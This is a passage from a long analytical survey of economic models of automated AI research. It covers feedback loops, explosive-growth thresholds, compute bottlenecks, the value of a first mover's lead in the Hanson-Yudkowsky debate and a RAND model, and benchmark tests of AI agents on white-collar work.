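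If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers grew in step with algorithmic efficiency, R would rise in proportion to A, and growth would accelerate whenever the return to research was above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop but notes that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. It also warns that limits on computing power or data may slow the loop.

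*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips, which is the closest of the three to the reinvestment loop. These figures are judgements, and they rest on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that was unpublished at the time.

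### A network of research sectors

Halperin and Houlden published their work in 2026 in a paper with Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek. The paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For instance, better AI helps to design better chips, and better chips run more AI. Both also raise output, part of which pays for further research and more computing power.

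Whether such a network accelerates depends on how strongly each sector affects every other. In an invented example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 percent advance in either one raises its own yearly progress by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because its yearly progress would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. If both advance by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so growth speeds up. For any number of sectors, growth explodes when the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, a standard measure of how much the network amplifies a change, exceeds 1. In the two-sector example, that eigenvalue is 1.1.

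*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, states the same condition in terms of money: growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Their calibration uses labour's share of income, published estimates of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. It implies that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double long-run growth, and automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

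In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, output in the equations becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity.

These figures depend most on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. In the growth models' production function, if AI takes over 5 percent of tasks and does a million times as much of them, output doubles at an elasticity of 1 but rises by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 with no workers moving to other tasks.

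Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 percent figure holds only without bottlenecks, which the six-year simulation also leaves out. They also show that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition is much more demanding than a fixed 13 percent, because automation has to keep advancing into work that is harder to automate. There is some historical support for the bottleneck view. According to Jones and Tonetti, firms have automated many tasks since 1950, yet growth has not exploded.

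Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030, in which faster research hardly raises productivity. The two papers don't contradict each other, because those scenarios include bottlenecks and leave out some of the feedback. But they give very different impressions of how much research automation matters.

Timing is another weak point. If the feedback loops are only just above the threshold, growth can still take many decades to run away. The six-year result also starts from the point where AI does all software research, so it gives no date for the singularity unless one knows when AI will reach that point.

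The 13 percent threshold still looks close for white-collar AI. White-collar workers earn about 45 percent of American wages, so AI that did 29 percent of their work would be doing 13 percent of all paid work. The threshold assumes that automation is spread evenly across sectors, which would not be true here. The uneven spread might help, because chip research is largely desk work and counts for more. AI confined to office work could set off explosive growth if the elasticity were 1, but it could not do so by itself with the lower elasticities that other economists use.

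### Is the present feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the technological loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort.

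They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15 percent per point. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart, so Opus 4.8 would need to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually raises productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency brings back only about 47 percent more research effort, or 0.56 of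 a doubling. The loop would need to bring back a full doubling to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

By the same equations, feedback with a strength of 0.56 would slightly more than double the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, but only as long as developers kept adding researchers and chips.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from employees rating their own productivity, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise 1.6-fold and the loop's strength would be about 0.2.

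One estimate they cite, however, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent a point, so a 9 percent gain would be enough. Their conclusion that feedback is too weak holds with their preferred estimates, but replacing one of them with another published estimate would reverse it.

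They also expect the loop to strengthen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This could mean that AI has become much more useful in research, or equally that research inputs are more than tripling each year, which would lower the estimated return to research.

An experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, offers more direct evidence. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The experiment shows that once the easy ideas have gone, buying more research from AI agents is a poor substitute for better researchers. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run on a small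 model, so it doesn't show how they would do on a developer's main research.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a more open-ended note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In it they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. The note and the paper are consistent if we read the 9 percent as an estimate of the recent past, which is little guide to the effects of a system that could do most of a researcher's job.

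Tadepalli's model of continuing automation separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, unlimited AI work on half of them could raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do nine tenths of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times the original output. But with a fixed stock of chips, automating more tasks leaves less computing power for each, so the developer needs efficiency gains to get near the ceiling.

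Progress accelerates if the ratios λη/β and λμ/((1 − σ)β) are both above 1. Here η (eta) measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ (mu) measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks only people can do, and σ is the elasticity. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for the first ratio and 3.45 for the second, but both have wide error ranges that include values below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges and assumed no growth in chips or staff, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations.

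That is close to even odds, and the largest source of uncertainty is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. A large enough change in this rate would also reverse the result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI developers know this rate much better than outsiders do.

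The technological loop might also improve the wrong skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader ability to do economically valuable work. AI could quickly get better at making training code run faster, where a computer can check the result, but improve slowly at negotiating a contract or handling an unusual insurance claim. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the automated share, and developers would get little extra revenue.

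### Chips as a bottleneck in research

All these estimates of the technological loop depend on how much AI researchers can do without more chips. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method can take a lot of computing power. AI researchers can make progress with the chips they have if good thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, a million of them would spend most of their time waiting to use the same machines.

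Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably substitutes. If they hardly changed that ratio, the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

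Their first specification treats all research computing power alike and gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two perfect complements. The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

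Whether software progress alone could cause an explosion depends on this difference. With an elasticity above 1, AI that can replace researchers causes an explosion if λ is greater than β, which some estimates suggest it is. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

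Neither result deserves much confidence. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-scale experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, so the second specification can't show how companies would respond if it did. If experiments on small models are a good enough guide to large ones, the first specification is nearer the truth. Developers do extrapolate from small experiments, but some of the improvements that matter most may work only at large scale.

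### When people still do the AI research

Chip bottlenecks weaken the technological loop much more than the economic one, because revenue can buy chips. The economic loop is also less likely to produce the wrong skills, since customers pay for work they actually need. But it depends on customers adopting the AI and on someone building the data centres. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower, and they note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

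The simple model shows roughly how this loop works when AI contributes nothing to AI research. A developer that triples its spending can buy about three times as many chips. If the return to research is 1, it also gets algorithms about three times as efficient, given enough time. Its effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then rises about ninefold. The loop pays for itself if this gain at least triples revenue.

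If each doubling of computing power raises revenue by a fifth of a doubling, as Shulman estimates for the computer industry, a ninefold gain in computing power would raise revenue only 1.55-fold. The waits in the simple model would then be 2, 3.9 and 7.5 years, and the loop would soon stop mattering. 80,000 Hours' figures for the leading AI companies are much more favourable. If their computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, their algorithmic efficiency threefold and their revenue four- to fivefold, a ninefold gain in effective computing power goes with a 3.4- to 5-fold rise in revenue. On these figures, the economic loop could already pay for each next step without help from AI researchers.

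That is probably too generous, because some of the new revenue comes from customers discovering products that already existed. The companies also spent investors' money to earn that revenue.

Even if the favourable figures are right, the developer's revenue can quadruple only a few times before it outgrows the market for white-collar work. Four quadruplings would take it from $10 billion to $2.6 trillion in about five and a half years. A fifth would take it to twice the American white-collar wage bill. Foreign customers and new kinds of work would allow another one or two, but price cuts and adaptation costs would probably slow growth well before then.

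The economic loop would add more if AI did part of the research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. If the return to research is 1, Shulman's historical estimate implies a strength of 0.4 for the economic loop, which is too low to accelerate growth alone. Adding 0.56 from the technological loop would bring the total to 0.96, just short of the threshold. With the more cautious figure of 0.2 for the technological loop, the total would be 0.6.

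As long as people do the AI research, income from AI's white-collar work could plausibly pay for several years of exponential growth in AI spending, and perhaps a short period of faster growth. It could not sustain that growth once AI was doing most of the white-collar work that employers will pay for.

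## Models of competition: what a first mover's lead is worth

The reinvestment models consider one developer, or one economy, in isolation. But a first mover has rivals, who can copy its methods and undercut its prices. Its lead may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending mainly on how fast everyone is growing and how long it can keep its advances to itself.

### Earning a way ahead of the world

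*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from the 2008 debate over whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, along with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. Much of the argument concerned brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains. An emulation would be very different from a language model, but the economics is similar because its owner could copy a skilled worker for the price of the computers needed to run the copy.

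Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that builds tools for making better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to use his team's tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

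Yudkowsky thought instead that Engelbart's team produced too little of the progress it relied on. If a team produces 1 percent of that progress, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by only half a percent. A project could advance faster than the rest of the world only if most of what drove its progress came from its own work. Yudkowsky believed that AI able to rewrite its own code could meet this condition. A company that sells AI for office work meets it only in part, because it buys chips, electricity and buildings from suppliers who also sell to its rivals.

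In the post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build brain emulations once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would attract enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could then be much more than a year ahead. The leader would start selling emulations when they cost less than the wages of some profession. The revenue might help it pull further ahead, but customers and regulators could take months or years to accept the product. Hanson granted that the leader might make trillions, and that its home country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he expected leaks to keep any lead from growing beyond that.

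Shulman replied that the leader would do better to put its emulations to work on emulation research. He described this with three quantities: s is the number of researcher-years spent on the design so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then:

Yearly gain in s = h × e

With a fixed amount of hardware, knowledge grows exponentially only if e rises exactly in proportion to s. Growth slows if e rises less than proportionally and accelerates if it rises more than proportionally. More hardware speeds up growth in every case. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology and supply the hardware. If that didn't happen, the company could have its emulations produce music, games and books, sell the work online and spend the proceeds on more computing power. This reinvestment loop is much like the one for white-collar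 AI.

Hanson objected that using one's own emulations isn't free. Suppose an AI researcher costs $2 an hour to run and customers would pay $20 an hour for it. A developer that uses it for its own research gives up $20 of revenue, so its cost is the same as for a rival that rents one. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson is right if the leader sells its best system to everyone and could always sell another hour at $20. Yudkowsky is right if the leader keeps the system secret, because rivals then can't rent it at any price. He is also right if selling more hours would lower the price, because using some internally then costs the leader less than $20 each.

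Miller also questioned whether higher revenue gives the leader any advantage in paying for research. He argued that a rival can raise all the money it needs if investors expect it to make good profits in the long run. Shulman accepted this only where lenders can count on repayment and governments don't seize the technology. Miller's point has become more important since, because investors now fund much of AI developers' spending in the expectation of future profits, so a developer with half the leader's revenue may still be able to buy as many chips.

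In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller argued that rivals would also have plenty of warning. Someone would build the first emulation for prestige, long before it could pay for itself. With $300 million, a group could rent roughly $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that the emulation worked. Everyone would then expect cheaper versions to follow, and governments would spend trillions to build them first. The first mover would therefore face well-funded competitors before it had earned anything. Miller worried that the American and Chinese militaries would each take large risks with safety to avoid losing.

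### Whether weaker systems would already be doing the work

A short lead could still matter if a small improvement in AI greatly increased what it could do, which Yudkowsky thought might happen. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet they do no engineering at all. Similarly, an AI system might be unable to do research because it lacks a single ability, and the first developer to add that ability would have no close competitor.

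Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes cannot pass between species. People copy each other's inventions, which has limited the gains of whoever had them first. He asked what would stop AI developers from doing the same. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems built to different designs could not easily share what they had learned, and that in 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program. That answer is weaker now, because developers publish trained models that other companies download and build on.

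Yudkowsky later debated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano whether, when a much more capable system arrives, slightly weaker systems will already be doing most of the same work. People who expect gradual progress often cite Christiano. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo summarises their view that growth would be continuous and spread across many projects, and that the leader's rivals would always be only slightly less powerful.

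If this is right, the first system to do 10 percent of white-collar work will enter a market that already has systems able to do 8 or 9 percent. So far, AI models have mostly improved in small steps, which supports Christiano's view. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a small rise in test scores could reflect a system gaining the last skill it needs to do a job without supervision.

Kokotajlo argues that a lead could be decisive even under gradual progress. Historically, a country whose weapons and industry were a few decades ahead of its neighbours' could have overpowered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would cover as much progress as those decades did. The comparison is loose, since a country that far ahead could not buy the parts and fuel it needed from its neighbours.

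Kokotajlo later withdrew one of the post's key arguments. He still thought a decisive lead was possible, but he had concluded that it becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed. Suppose, for example, that a leader makes a tenth of the field's advances, keeps each one secret for a year and uses everything its rivals publish. The rivals lack only the leader's own work from the past year, which puts them about five weeks behind. If the leader made half of all advances, they would be six months behind. Under these assumptions, the lead equals the leader's share of all progress multiplied by the time it can keep a secret. Secrecy therefore helps a dominant developer far more than one of several similar ones.

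### How much a lead multiplies

Suppose the revenues of two developers follow the same exponential path, with one L months behind the other. If revenue doubles every D months, the leader always earns 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower. The same formula applies to the output of two countries.

| Output or revenue doubles every | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about 3 percent a year) | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
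| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

A first mover with a four-month lead would be 1 percent larger than its rival if both grew at the pace of an ordinary economy, but 16 times as large if both doubled every month. People who disagree about whether a short lead matters may therefore disagree only about how fast growth will be.

The leading AI companies' revenue, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year, lies between these extremes. At that rate, a developer four months ahead earns 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as its follower. This is a strong position for a company, but the follower can still afford whatever the leader could four months earlier.

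If two developers reinvest and grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. The difference in dollars keeps growing, but the follower stays four months behind. The ratio and the delay increase only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than the follower.

When growth is faster than exponential, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in relative output. Suppose the leader's output after t years is 1/(10 − t) and the follower is four months behind, so its output is 1/(10.33 − t). The leader's output is 1.03 times the follower's at the start, 1.33 times after nine years, and 4.3 times after 9.9 years. At ten years, the leader's output becomes infinite in the equation, so the real economy must leave this path before then.

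The value of the lead depends on what happens next. Suppose two AI companies each eventually level off at $300 billion in annual revenue because they have run out of work to automate. The follower catches up completely, but over the whole period the leader has earned about $100 billion more, or four months of revenue at the final level. This one-time gain is large, but it doesn't compound.

The same arithmetic applies to countries. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. According to Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the essay emphasises that a country growing faster than others could become dominant through economic size alone, without conquest. Under the equations above, this is hard to achieve with a short lead. Suppose a country produces about a quarter of world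 output, and the rest of the world follows the same accelerating path four months later. The country overtakes everyone else combined only two months before its output becomes infinite in the equation. By then its output is 60 times its starting level, and the next doubling takes one month. With a one-year lead, it overtakes them six months before that point, when its output is 20 times its starting level.

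AI restricted to office work is very unlikely to let a country outgrow the world. In the growth models with an elasticity of 0.5, automating all white-collar work raised output at most 3.3-fold, even if every displaced worker found another job. On the accelerating path, a four-month head start gives an output lead of only 11 percent when output reaches that level. A country could outgrow the world with a short head start only if its AI also did most physical work, or if rivals could not follow the same path.

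### Who collects the gain

A lead matters to a company mainly because the company can charge more while nobody else offers the same thing. Suppose the AI in the hypothetical country, where one developer's system can do $500 billion worth of white-collar work a year, costs $50 billion a year to run. Replacing people with AI then saves $450 billion a year, and how the developer and its customers divide that saving depends on competition.

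If the developer is the only supplier and charges half of the $500 billion that people would earn for the same work, it takes in $250 billion and makes $200 billion after $50 billion in running costs. Its customers save the other $250 billion. If a second developer has an equally good system, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price falls close to running cost. Customers then save nearly $450 billion.

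The case in between is probably the most realistic. Suppose the rival's system can do $400 billion of the work, and the rival sells that work at its running cost of $40 billion. The leader can then charge no more than $40 billion for the same tasks, but it can still charge half the wage for the remaining $100 billion of work, which only its system can do.

| Competition ($ billion a year) | Customers pay | Developer keeps | Customers keep |
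|---|---|---|---|
| Sole supplier | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Rival can do four fifths of the work | 90 | 40 | 410 |
| Rivals are equally good | 50 | 0 | 450 |

A rival that is 20 percent worse reduces the leader's profit by 80 percent. The leader profits only from work that no other system can do, so automating a large share of work does not necessarily make the first mover rich.

The profit also lasts only as long as the lead. If the rival catches up after four months, the leader will have made about $13 billion from being ahead. In the simple reinvestment model, this would pay for the first improvement, which costs $10 billion, but not the second, which costs $30 billion. Adaptation costs can prolong the profit by discouraging customers from switching. Estimating how quickly rivals catch up and what margins AI companies earn requires evidence from the historical record and the companies' accounts.

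The economy's gains can keep compounding even if the first mover's don't, because customers can invest the $450 billion a year they save. But developers that sell at running cost need outside money for the next improvement, and investors will provide it only if they expect someone to earn a profit later. Intense competition therefore speeds up the adoption of existing AI but weakens the main reason to fund better systems.

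If competition keeps prices low, a country whose firms buy AI from abroad gets most of the gain without having built anything. The first mover's home country gains much more than others only if its own firms adopt the AI sooner or the developer can charge foreigners well above cost.

### A model of two rival economies

Sytsma models when a temporary head start becomes a "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader's economy pulls away and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The model has two blocs, which can be single countries, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, hardware and deployment (how much AI labour each economy uses). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

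Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − hardware penalty

Change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ (lambda) terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap fades as the follower imitates and invests. β measures how much developers learn from having AI in use, ρ (rho) how much improved technology speeds up deployment, and μ (mu) how much of a bloc's higher income goes into hardware. The penalty applies when the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and only AI that runs counts towards learning. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

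The leader can pull away in three ways. The most direct is through a positive λx, which means that a technology gap makes itself wider, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The other two can work even when λx is negative and technology leaks to the follower.

When hardware is plentiful, the condition is βρ > λxλz, meaning that learning from use and faster deployment must together be stronger than the forces that close the two gaps. If both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, which halves them in about three and a half years, the product of β and ρ must exceed 0.04, as it does when each is slightly above 0.2.

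When hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, a lead becomes permanent if βμ > λx(λh − μ), where β measures how much developers learn from running AI, μ is the rate of investment in hardware, and λx and λh are the rates at which the technology and hardware gaps fade. This is the closest the model comes to the reinvestment loop, in which income buys hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and developers learn from running it. Sytsma's values of μ represent annual AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of a bloc's output. If the technology gap fades at 0.2 a year and the hardware gap at 0.25, then with μ at 0.01, or about 1 percent of output, β must exceed 4.8, far above the report's maximum of 1. The threshold falls to 0.8 with μ at 0.05 and to 0.3 with μ at 0.1. Reinvestment alone therefore makes a lead permanent only if a country spends on AI hardware at something like a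 wartime rate or learns a great deal from using AI.

### What the 4,000 simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. In each run, the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained extra ground in technology, deployment and hardware. The extra ground ranged from small to very large, so head starts of the same length could produce very different leads. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start would put the leader about sevenfold ahead in each of the three areas. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

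| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap widens, but by year 20 the leader's income averages only about 1.3 times the follower's.

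In this model, whether the gap closes depends mainly on the strength of the feedback after the head start, and little on the head start's length. Because the equations are linear, any lead eventually grows without limit if the feedback is strong enough and fades if it is too weak. A longer head start mainly means that the gap reaches 100-fold within the 20-year period instead of later.

A 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Half of all runs (2,024) reached that gap. In 1,942 of these, technology was self-reinforcing. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 on deployment alone.

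These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers, so they are not probabilities. The range for λx runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five draws in eight make technology self-reinforcing before the simulation begins. More than three quarters of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. The simulations thus support the claim that a lead probably becomes decisive if AI speeds up its own development mainly for whoever is ahead, and rarely does otherwise.

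The upper limit of 0.5 is a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses a factor of four. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from leaking to the follower. If the leader kept only a tenth from leaking, the limit would fall to about 0.2, and the share of draws that are self-reinforcing would fall from five in eight to four in ten. The model reduces Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about leaks to this one fraction, which nobody has yet measured well.

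Very few runs depended on deployment alone, because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it deploys more AI, and from then on the outcome depends on how much it reinvests. The condition for the deployment-only case is not hard to meet within the chosen ranges, since about two thirds of random values of β and ρ satisfy it even where the technology and deployment gaps fade fastest. For white-collar AI, the hardware shortage makes access to chips and power at least as important as having customers.

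Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 percent of those with it. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries through technical standards and procurement rules prevented the gap in 15 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology and under 1 percent of those with it. Acting earlier helped, and the strongest chip restrictions prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs if they began early.

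The measures do poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because of how the report represents them. The medium package lowers λx by 0.04, while its sampled values go up to 0.5, so λx usually stays positive. A measure that stopped the leader from using AI in its own research would lower λx far more. The figures for the other group come from only about 80 runs.

### What the RAND model leaves out

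The main model assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, which removes the bottlenecks that limited output in the growth models. In an appendix, Sytsma instead treats AI and human labour as imperfect substitutes. He finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, but that extra deployment adds less to income while people still do much of the work. This effect disappears as AI labour becomes dominant.

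That last result holds only when the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1. At an elasticity of 2, the appendix's formula implies that a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the total supply of effective labour by 0.5 percent when AI and people contribute equally, and by 0.91 percent when there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the increase is still 0.5 percent when they contribute equally, but only 0.01 percent when there is 100 times as much AI labour. At that lower elasticity, the leader could deploy far more AI than the follower and gain almost nothing from the difference.

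The leader's income could still pull further ahead in the model at an elasticity of 0.5, because the model assumes that better technology makes human and AI labour more productive by the same percentage. That assumption is generous for AI that can only do office work, since physical work would gain much less.

The two blocs also don't trade goods or AI services. In the pricing example, competition passed most of the gain to customers, many of whom could be in the follower's economy. Even a sole supplier that charged half the wage would leave them half the value of the work. A follower that can buy the leader's AI becomes richer as the AI improves, and can spend some of the gain on catching up. The RAND result is therefore most relevant if the leader refuses to sell or the follower refuses to buy.

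Finally, the follower in the model catches up at the same rate however far behind it is. Sytsma acknowledges that a larger gap might make imitation more rewarding and so faster, in which case the leader's advantage would settle at a very large but finite size. With strong enough imitation, it would settle at a much smaller size. A follower 100 times poorer than the leader would have a very strong reason to copy it, and if imitation costs were low, it would need to spend only a small part of what the leader had spent.

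## Controlled tests: how much white-collar work AI can do

The models of growth and competition assume a value for the share of work that is automated. Nobody has measured that share directly, but researchers have given AI systems real or realistic office assignments and compared the results with professionals' work. The scores depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 percent of the assignments in one test and 2.5 percent in another.

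### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, systems that can operate software and work through many steps unaided, on 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything a human professional had delivered, such as a floor plan with renderings or an animated advertisement. The professionals' work had taken an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633 per project. Human evaluators compared the two versions and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

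In October 2025 the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 percent. With so few projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by nearly 5 points either way, but that is too little to explain a sixfold rise. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

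Some of the rise came from giving agents more time, money and tools. The first agents had one hour per project and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a budget of $30. In July, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a second agent that criticised each draft, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the longer time limit and much of the software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4 percent. Better models therefore probably explain most of the later gain.

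### Single deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test in which each task is to produce one document or file. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are typical of 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's version with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

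According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human level in the first results, from autumn 2025, and the win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10 to 35 percent in a year. By February 2026, the best score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent, Brand and Burnham report. Graders preferred its work in 60 percent of comparisons and called a tie in another 14 percent.

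OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain can't be added to the 74 percent, because the two versions contain different tasks.

### One organisation's own work

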